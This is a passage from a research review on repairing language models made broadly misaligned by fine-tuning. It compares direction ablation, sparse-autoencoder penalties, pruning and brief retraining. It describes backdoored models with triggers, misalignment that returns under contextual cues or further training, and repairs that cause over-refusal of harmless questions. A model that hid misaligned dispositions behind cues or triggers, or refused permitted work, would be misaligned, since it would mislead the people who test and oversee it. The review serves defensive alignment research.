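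*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repairs to Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B survive further training. Some of the models had learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, and others misbehaved broadly after training on insecure code. The researchers repaired them with several kinds of retraining, then trained them again on either the original bad data or 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers often left the fault easy to reactivate. In most settings, the repair lasted longest when the model was trained to recover from half-written bad answers. The researchers did not test excision, though their procedure would suit it. For instance, Orgad's pruned models regained much of their harmful ability after 30 examples, but interpreting that result requires a comparison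 with the original model.

The further training needs careful design. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, the difference in answer length that had exaggerated the models' recovery also made them seem to resist becoming misaligned again. When the lengths were matched, the models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered.

Perturbing a model's activations can also reveal that a behaviour was only suppressed. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that holding chosen sparse-autoencoder latents at fixed values can stop a behaviour that remains recoverable through other parts of the activations. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small network but does not establish that language models work the same way.

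### Keeping the persona subspace out during training

Nadaf's study of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from July 2026, tried the widest range of interventions on one structure. The structure is a persona subspace, consisting of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf extracted it from the original model by contrasting reckless and careful speakers, before any harmful fine-tuning. Projecting it out is direction ablation for several directions at once. Nadaf applied this at every token throughout LoRA fine-tuning on risky financial advice, then switched it off before testing:

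| Projected out during training | Misaligned answers | Trained bad advice, on financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 27.5% | 89.4% |

Each row's misalignment rate comes from 2,100 answers across three training runs. The effect also held in variations of the experiment. After a second pass over the data, the rate was 0.02% with the projection and 25.3% without it. When the training data was reckless sports advice, the projection reduced the rate from 25.9% to zero.

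The last column shows that the trained behaviour disappeared, although Nadaf had required it to stay within five percentage points of its usual rate. This is partly because the same alignment score decides whether an answer counts as broadly misaligned and whether it counts as the trained bad advice, so anything that makes all answers more aligned drives both figures to zero. A model trained on good advice kept its behaviour fully under the same projection, but this was inevitable because good advice scores as aligned. The experiment therefore can't show whether a useful skill learned alongside the harm would survive. Nadaf also could not tell whether the projection had blocked misalignment in particular or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

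A less welcome explanation is that the projection itself may have pushed the model towards recklessness during training, so the weights needed to learn less of it to fit the bad advice. Nadaf reports that the original model's component is negative, on the side away from misalignment, and projection sets it to zero. Once the projection stopped, this careful component would return and the bad advice would disappear. Projecting out a random subspace would have no such effect, because the model barely uses it. If this explanation is right, turning the projection back on might bring back the bad advice, but Nadaf tested these models only with it off.

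### Projecting the subspace out afterwards

The owner of an already misaligned model can no longer intervene during its training. When Nadaf applied the same projection to such a model while it generated answers, the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction of 36% (95% interval about 17% to 52%). Projecting out a random subspace instead raised the rate very slightly, to 28.2%.

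So the persona subspace matters, but most of the misalignment survives without it. As with single directions, either the model also misbehaves by other routes or the projection is too weak. Nadaf also applied the same projection to a model built to misbehave through a single steering direction, and none of its 2,800 answers were misaligned. The projection can apparently block one route completely, so the fine-tuned model probably has several.

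### Three edits to the weights

Nadaf then tried three permanent edits and concluded that editing weights after training does not remove the misaligned disposition. The evidence is narrower than this conclusion suggests, because only one edit changed a misaligned model and the other two changed the original safe model.

All three edits use the weight form of direction ablation, but apply it only to a few matrices or to the weight update. Nadaf did not have a judge rate any answers from the edited models. The measure was a log-probability margin, averaged over a set of questions $q$, each with one misaligned answer $a^+$ and one aligned answer $a^-$ of similar length:

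$$\mathcal{M} = \text{average of } \big[\log p(a^+ \mid q) - \log p(a^- \mid q)\big]$$

A higher margin means the model finds the misaligned answers relatively more likely.

Nadaf used one edit to test whether being malicious is separable from being able to portray malice. Nadaf found a direction for the general disposition by describing the assistant as misaligned or aligned, and another for portrayal by asking a helpful assistant to quote a villain or a neutral character. Removing the second from the first left a direction that should carry only the disposition. Nadaf then deleted this direction from six matrices of the original model, the two that write to the residual stream at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. If the two were separable, the misalignment margin should have fallen much more than the margin for portraying bad characters. The misalignment margin fell by 0.23 and the portrayal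 margin by 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant. The edit therefore gave no evidence of a separate disposition that could be removed.

The edit that did attempt a repair subtracted the persona subspace from a LoRA update. Nadaf took released models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, removed the part of each update that writes along the subspace, and kept the rest:

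| Model | Margin added by fine-tuning | Margin removed by the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 30.1 | 0.03 |
| Financial | 30.9 | 0.15 |
| Sports | 30.6 | 0.09 |

At best, the edit undid about half a percent of what fine-tuning had done. In the medical and sports models, it weakened the trained advice more than the broad misalignment.

The third edit removed the whole persona subspace, up to 12 directions, from the same six matrices of the original model. Nadaf used this edit for the reconstitution test described below.

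### Why subtracting 0.3% of the update does so little

The fine-tuning barely changed the weights along the persona directions. Only about 0.3% of the update's total size was inside the persona subspace. If size means the sum of the squared entries, a random 12-dimensional subspace of the 5,120 available dimensions would hold 0.23% on average.

A small part of a model can still matter a great deal, as Orgad's pruning experiments showed, so size alone does not explain the failure. It helps to follow what happens in one matrix. Let $u$ be a persona direction and $h$ the matrix's input before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to the matrix, and changes in earlier layers add $\Delta h$ to its input. What the matrix writes along $u$ then changes by

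$$u^{\top}\Delta W\,(h + \Delta h) \;+\; u^{\top} W\,\Delta h$$

Subtracting the persona part of the update removes only the first term. The second term remains because it comes from the original matrix, which already writes along $u$ when given the right input.

Suppose the original matrix writes 2 units along $u$ for every unit of some input feature, and fine-tuning raises that feature from 0 to 3 by changing earlier layers. The matrix now writes 6 more units along $u$, even if $\Delta W$ contains nothing in that direction. In that case, a search of the update for the persona direction would find nothing to subtract.

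A result from training supports this account. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the gradient at every step, so that the update could not write along it. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. It had learned to use the persona directions without writing to them directly.

### The reconstitution test

Nadaf's reconstitution test measures how easily an edited model can be made misaligned. It adds the leading persona direction to the activations at the three layers and records the dose at which the margin first rises 4 above its starting value. The dose is expressed as a fraction of the activations' typical size. Nadaf reasoned that if an edit had truly removed the disposition, the model would need a larger dose, or its margin would rise more slowly.

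| Model | Direction added | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Dose at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | not reached |

The edited model needed the same dose as the unedited one, and its margin rose about 21% faster. Nadaf also repeated the extraction on the edited model to check whether the persona had moved to new directions. About 97% of the structure was back inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

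The test shows that this edit gave the model no protection. It provides much less evidence about removal, because the edited model had never been misaligned and so had no acquired harm to remove. By the standard set out above, a successfully repaired model should need the same dose as the original safe model.

The result is also close to what one would expect from the test's design. The edit stops six matrices from writing along the persona directions, but the test adds the persona direction from outside, after those matrices have produced their output. The later layers that read it are unchanged, so they should respond much as before. Measuring each model's rise from its own starting margin also hides any benefit the edit had before the direction was added. A 48-layer model has 96 such matrices, and the 90 that Nadaf left alone can still write along the persona directions, which explains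 the 97% without anything having to grow back.

The onset also comes well before any visible misbehaviour. A rise of 4 in the margin makes a misaligned answer about 55 times more likely relative to the aligned one, but the original model's average margin, on a larger set of question pairs, was −79. When Nadaf had a judge read the original model's answers, 0.3% were misaligned at a dose of 0.15 and 45.4% at a dose of 0.30.

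A more informative version of the test would edit a misaligned model and measure the push needed to bring its misaligned answers back to a fixed rate. It would then compare this with the push needed to bring the original model, from before the harmful fine-tuning, to the same rate. If the edited model needed a much smaller push, the edit would have only suppressed the harm.

Nadaf also gave the edited model a prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected, without pushing its activations. The margin rose. The paper's main text reports that it crossed the onset threshold, but the appendix reports that it did not. This was a single reading on a model that had never been misaligned.

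### What Nadaf did not try

All three edits took directions found in the activations and removed them from the weights' output. Nadaf states that the failures apply to edits using this activation basis, not to weight editing in general.

An alternative is to edit the directions that fine-tuning uses most. Nadaf found eight directions shared by the updates of the three released models. These directions held 17% of a new fine-tune's weight change, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. Blocking them during training lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but lowered the judged misalignment rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also badly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf never removed these directions from a finished model. Doing so might work better than the edits above, but removing the largest part of an update also risks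 removing any useful skill it taught.

None of the edits applied Arditi's permanent ablation to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Subtracting from the update left the original matrices unchanged, and the other two edits covered only three layers. Applying the full ablation to a misaligned model would at least stop the second term in the formula above from writing along the persona directions.

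One independent researcher did the study on one model, trained only with LoRA. Nadaf recomputed 24 headline figures from the raw data, and all matched, but more than half of the entries in the study's numerical record have never been rechecked. The 36% reduction was measured from judged answers and compared with a random control, so it is much better evidence about repair than the three weight edits are.

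### Misalignment that returns by another route

*BLOCK-EM* gives clearer evidence that a model can keep its misalignment while the suspected cause stays suppressed. The method acts during training, so it is not excision. It picks 20 sparse-autoencoder latents at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that can both cause and reduce misalignment, then penalises fine-tuning for moving them in the harmful direction. For a latent whose activity rises with misalignment, the penalty is

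$$\lambda \cdot \max(0,\; z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{original}})^2$$

where $z$ is the latent's activity and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero as long as the latent is no more active than in the original model. Latents whose activity falls with misalignment get the reverse penalty.

A model fine-tuned without a penalty for one pass over a set of bad financial advice gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A very strong penalty cut this to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 lowered misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence. The models still gave the bad financial advice they had learned.

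When training continued, the misalignment came back. The misalignment rate reached about 32% after two passes with a moderately strong penalty. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents had not become active again.

The researchers investigated how the misalignment returned. It still returned when they froze the layers above layer 20, so those layers had not needed to change. Replacing the model's layer-20 activations with the original model's, for each token it generated, removed the misalignment completely. The harmful signal was therefore already present at layer 20, outside the penalised latents. The researchers searched that layer again and found 20 more latents that could steer misalignment, on average a bit more than half as strongly as the first set. Penalising a larger set of 100 latents, including new ones, lowered the rate of misalignment at every stage of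 training, but it remained unclear whether even longer training would overcome the penalty.

Nadaf's projection did remain effective through a second pass over the data, possibly because it covered the relevant directions better. But the models in *BLOCK-EM* also kept giving bad financial advice, while Nadaf's did not. A model that must keep giving bad advice is under constant pressure to find an internal way to do so, and any way it finds may also produce the broader misalignment.

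Showing that a chosen latent has stopped activating doesn't show that the harm is gone. If an owner cuts out a direction and then resumes fine-tuning on the same data, the model may rebuild the behaviour elsewhere. Drake and Eberstadt found that deliberately steering away from a direction during training can make matters even worse.

### Misalignment behind contextual cues

A model can also pass ordinary tests because they lack the context in which it misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In April 2026, they tested three interventions that lower the usual misalignment rate: mixing good examples into the bad data, training on good examples afterwards, and giving an innocent reason for the bad behaviour in the training prompts. None of these is excision. The cue was a coding template for the first three rows below and an educational framing for the last:

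| Model and training | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a stated educational purpose | near zero | 7.1% |

After good data was mixed in, the misalignment remained but mostly appeared only when the cue was present. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, leaving only 0.41% misalignment, although the original GPT-4o scored zero on the same test. The educational result varied between models and was only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

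The cue can also be an everyday topic. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The third intervention, a form of inoculation, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting. When the test question asked for that formatting, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did, but when the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

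Like inoculation, Nadaf's training-time projection was used throughout training but not during the test. This is another reason to test those models with the projection switched back on.

Excision might be less vulnerable to cues than these methods. A projection deletes the same directions whatever the prompt contains, so a cue can restore the misalignment only through directions or weights that the repair didn't change. But some misalignment survived Nadaf's projection of a finished model, which suggests that the remaining directions or weights can still produce it, and a cue might strengthen their effect.

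Researchers could run the test with little effort by giving the original, damaged and repaired models the same cues and comparing a few hundred answers from each. Choosing the cues is harder, because they have to resemble the harmful training data. A company that did the fine-tuning can take them from its own files, but someone repairing a model of unknown origin would have to guess.

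## Collateral damage, and how excision compares with brief retraining

A good repair leaves the model able to do its job as well as harmless under every cue. Cutting something out of a model usually weakens some other ability, and the owner could instead train the model briefly on good examples. For lost refusal, the most direct comparison favours brief retraining on every measure reported. For emergent misalignment, the evidence is indirect but mostly favours brief retraining too.

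### What a repair can break

A repair can damage at least four things, and each needs its own test:

| What may suffer | A test that would catch it |
|---|---|
| The skill the user fine-tuned for | New examples of the user's own task |
| General ability | Knowledge benchmarks, plus coding and open-ended writing |
| Willingness to answer harmless questions | Harmless questions with alarming words or on sensitive subjects |
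| Portraying or reasoning about bad characters | Dialogue for villains, and questions about why a plan is wrong |

The usual measure of general ability is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions on subjects from law to physics. Its average can hide serious damage. After pruning, Orgad's Llama model refused 70% of ordinary questions about personal finance. If such questions made up 1% of a benchmark, those refusals would lower the average by at most 0.7 points, which could easily be dismissed as noise. MMLU might not show even that drop, because a model that refuses to give financial advice can still choose one of four listed answers.

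Few repair studies test the fourth item, though it matters to novelists who want convincing villains and to fraud investigators who want to predict what a swindler would do next. Nadaf tested it and found that portrayals of bad characters got worse in one experiment and the trained advice disappeared in another, so the narrow skill needs a separate check too.

At worst, pruning makes the model stop working. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes a test of Antidote on models with a backdoor that made them harmful when a prompt contained a Shakespearean trigger. On base models with no safety training, pruning failed to isolate the backdoor and the models collapsed completely.

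### Why cuts spill over

A weight passes a signal from one unit to another whatever the text is about, so deleting it affects every computation that used the signal. Directions overlap in a similar way. Suppose a later layer reads something useful along a direction $f$, and $f$ has a cosine of $c$ with the harmful direction $v$. For an activation $h$, the two operations change that reading by

$$\text{ablation: } -c\,(h \cdot v) \qquad\qquad \text{subtracting } \alpha v\text{: } -c\,\alpha$$

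With $c = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 8$, steering shifts the useful reading by 2.4 on every token. Ablation shifts it by 0.6 if the activation's component along $v$ is 2, and not at all if the component is zero. Ablation should therefore do less damage on text unrelated to the harm, unless ordinary text also has a large component along $v$.

Research from autumn 2026 on individual neurons might seem to make clean cuts more plausible. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a pole. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the estimate depends on what counts as one job.

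Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

But a neuron with one job can still serve many purposes. One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John", both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting this neuron to make the model worse at hacking would also make it slightly worse at writing about the New Testament. Most neurons' jobs involve concepts of this kind, and many of the same concepts appear in both harmful and harmless text.

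Fine-tuning seems to reuse functions that neurons learned in pretraining. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached this conclusion by comparing fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with their base versions. If this is correct, deleting a neuron that contributes to the harmful behavior also removes its original function.

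In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This does not show that most neurons are dispensable, because they chose the weakest activations afresh for each input, and a neuron that is idle on one token may be essential on the next. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same rise in loss. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A behaviour in a large model may therefore involve more neurons than experiments on a small one suggest.

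Readable neurons probably help excision most by making damage easier to predict. The weights that Orgad's team pruned were scattered through the network, but many of them must lead into or out of particular neurons. Reading descriptions of those neurons before pruning could help researchers choose which harmless subjects to test afterwards.

### Steering after fine-tuning and during it

The best-known comparison of side effects comes from the 2025 persona-vectors study by Runjin Chen and colleagues. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. The method can extract one from only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

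Chen's team tested the vectors on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Subtracting the vector from a fine-tuned model while it ran suppressed the trait but also lowered the MMLU score, more so at higher strengths. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards limited the trait with little loss on MMLU. This is expected from the formula above. Subtraction shifts every token the model processes, including those in a physics question, whereas a model steered only during training runs without any shift afterwards.

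MMLU turned out to be a poor guide to the side effects of the second method, as Tang and colleagues showed when they added three safety tests. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that taught them to invent facts, and added the hallucination vector during training at a range of strengths. MMLU moved by no more than 2.1 points within any series of runs, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench changed enormously:

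| Model | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector did little to reduce the hallucination trait it targeted, leaving at least 70% of it in every model. The increase in refusals seems to be an unintended benefit, and much of it may only offset damage from the fine-tuning data. But the third safety test used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, which is designed to detect exaggerated refusals, and left out the harmless ones. It is therefore unclear whether the models became safer or just refused more of everything.

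The safety tests gave conflicting results for the sycophancy vector. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, steering raised compliance with the unsafe XSTest prompts from 42% to 59%, while the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%. These are single runs without error bars, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Still, a repair study that reports only one safety benchmark could easily mislead readers.

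Tang's team tested subtraction only on the original models, where it reduced both traits to below 6%. Answers mostly stayed coherent, but subtracting the hallucination vector at full strength in Llama cut coherence to 40%.

The comparison between the two methods is only partly relevant to someone whose model is already damaged, because steering during training has to happen before the damage. A fairer way to judge repairs would be to plot the unwanted trait against the wanted one, as *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) does for training-time methods across nine set-ups. This would make it easy to spot a method that only looks good because it weakens both traits.

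### Retraining on a few good examples

Brief retraining works well on ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of misbehaviours, every kind became rarer, but some had not returned to their normal level after 180 training steps.

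For lost refusal, one example can be enough. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, trained damaged models for ten passes on a single exchange in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the model declines. They also compared this with two kinds of excision. The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned to write database queries in SQL:

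| Repair | Harmful requests answered | SQL score | MMLU | Added processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8 | none |
| Pruning (Antidote) | 10.8% | 92.5 | 44.1 | 0.04 hours |
| Restoring weights (Yang and colleagues) | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9 | 1.33 hours |
| Retraining on one example | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8 | 0.02 hours |

Retraining was safer and quicker, and it had almost no side effects. The damage from pruning may also be worse than it looks. The SQL score measures how many words a query shares with the correct one, so a query with one wrong column name scores highly even though it doesn't run.

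The comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who invented the method that won, and the model was only mildly damaged. In a harder test, they used 100 harmful examples to push the success rate of harmful requests above 95% in three other models. Retraining on one example cut the rate to 0.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10.0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 16.4% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. All three rates are lower than those of the original models, which suggests that retraining added new refusals as well as restoring old ones. Some of the new refusals may be of harmless questions that sound dangerous, which the main tests do not include.

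"One example" also understates the work involved, because an algorithm first chose that example from 256 candidates, partly by comparing the retrained model's answers with the original model's. In a Llama-2 model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, retraining on a refusal about malware cut the rate to 16.4%, and retraining on a refusal to give personal financial advice cut it to 15.2%. Each of three refusals of vaguer requests cut it to 0.3% or less. An owner can skip the search, though, by reusing one of those three. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples, but only because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten.

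Why should so little training be enough? Zhang and colleagues split the gradient $g$ of the loss on the safe example into its main components, and found that the top 20 were sufficient to repair a model directly:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \alpha\,\eta \sum_{i=1}^{20} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $\theta$ is a damaged weight matrix, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\sigma_i$ the size of component $i$, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ its output and input directions. Many harmful requests still succeeded when the multiplier $\alpha$ was below about 0.8, and the model began refusing harmless requests when $\alpha$ was above 1.2.

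The low rank is not very surprising, because each token contributes only a rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a short exchange can't produce a gradient of high rank. It is more informative that the directions from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those averaged over the whole safety set. Most refusals apparently push the weights in similar directions, so one is a good substitute for many. The formula edits the weights directly, which makes the distinction between retraining and editing less clear. Unlike excision, it adds a push towards refusal without locating the harmful changes.

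More retraining is not necessarily better. When Zhang and colleagues used additional safety examples, safety hardly improved and performance on the user's task fell noticeably. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports much worse results from retraining on a large public collection of human preferences about answers. Repairing Llama 3.1 with LoRA in one case lowered its average score on useful tasks from 77.5 to 55.8, a far larger drop than any excision method caused in the table above. Gemma 2 kept its abilities, but most of the retraining methods had little effect on safety. An owner therefore has to run the same tests for collateral damage after retraining as after excision.

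### Does retraining only suppress the harm?

Wang's team found that GPT-4o was less likely to write insecure code after retraining on secure code than after retraining on health advice, although both almost eliminated the broad misalignment. They suggest that examples from the original subject reverse the fine-tuning more effectively, while examples from another subject mainly suppress its spread.

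The later tests by Dubiński and colleagues give some reason for suspicion even when there is plenty of good data. A coding cue still brought out misaligned answers from GPT-4o a fraction of a percent of the time, mostly on two of the eight questions. Repeating the experiment with a different set of harmless examples gave consistent results.

Excision leaves much more misalignment than this. In the tests by Drake and Eberstadt and by Nadaf, ablation left roughly 10% and 18% of answers misaligned without a cue, respectively. The models and training data differ, so the figures don't measure the gap precisely. GPT-4o trained on insecure code may also be easy to repair. But even if retraining only suppresses misalignment, it has so far done so more thoroughly than ablation.

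One result on lost refusal counts against the idea that brief retraining merely suppresses the harmful change. Zhang and colleagues gave three models a backdoor by training them to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Retraining on a single refusal lowered the success rate of triggered requests from 92.7% to 0.0% in Llama, from 92.7% to 10.6% in Qwen and from 82.4% to 18.2% in Mistral, even though that example contained no trigger. It would be useful to know whether the repair survives further training on harmless data.

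Efforts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have gone less well. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to "unlearn" cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Refusing is enough to make a model safe against a polite request, but someone worried about a determined attacker would want the knowledge removed, and neither brief retraining nor pruning reliably does that.

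### When a cut is still worth making

A shortage of trusted data is rarely a good reason to prefer excision to brief retraining. Retraining can use a single refusal or about a hundred good answers, which are easy to write, whereas most excision methods need dozens to thousands of harmful prompts or answers to find what to remove.

The argument for excision is stronger when the owner doesn't know what is wrong. Retraining on good examples can only correct behaviour related to those examples, so it may miss a fault that is rare or has an unusual trigger. The tools for excision can help diagnose such faults, even if the owner never permanently removes anything. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and the activation of OpenAI's toxic persona latent rose before GPT-4o failed any of the usual test questions. An owner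 who found a sarcastic persona this way could write retraining examples to correct it.

A temporary cut can also test a hypothesis about where harm passes through the model. If replacing the outputs of five attention heads removes most of the misalignment and replacing those of random heads does not, the hypothesis is right about much of the harm. The owner can then undo the cut by no longer replacing the outputs, but can undo retraining only if someone kept the old weights.

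Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, although LoRA narrows the difference. Estimating and ablating a direction requires only running the model, so someone who can run a 32-billion-parameter model but not train it may have no better option. B-TAP and Yang's method lack this advantage because both need gradients.

There is no proper comparison of excision and retraining on emergent misalignment. *SLDR* and *Safety at One Shot* both compare retraining with pruning and reversion, but *Safety at One Shot* covers only lost refusal. A better test would repair copies of the same misaligned model in four ways: ablation, restoring weights, retraining on 120 good answers, and excision followed by the same retraining. If the combined repair withstood cues and further training better than retraining alone, with no greater loss of skill, excision would provide a benefit that retraining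 alone can't.
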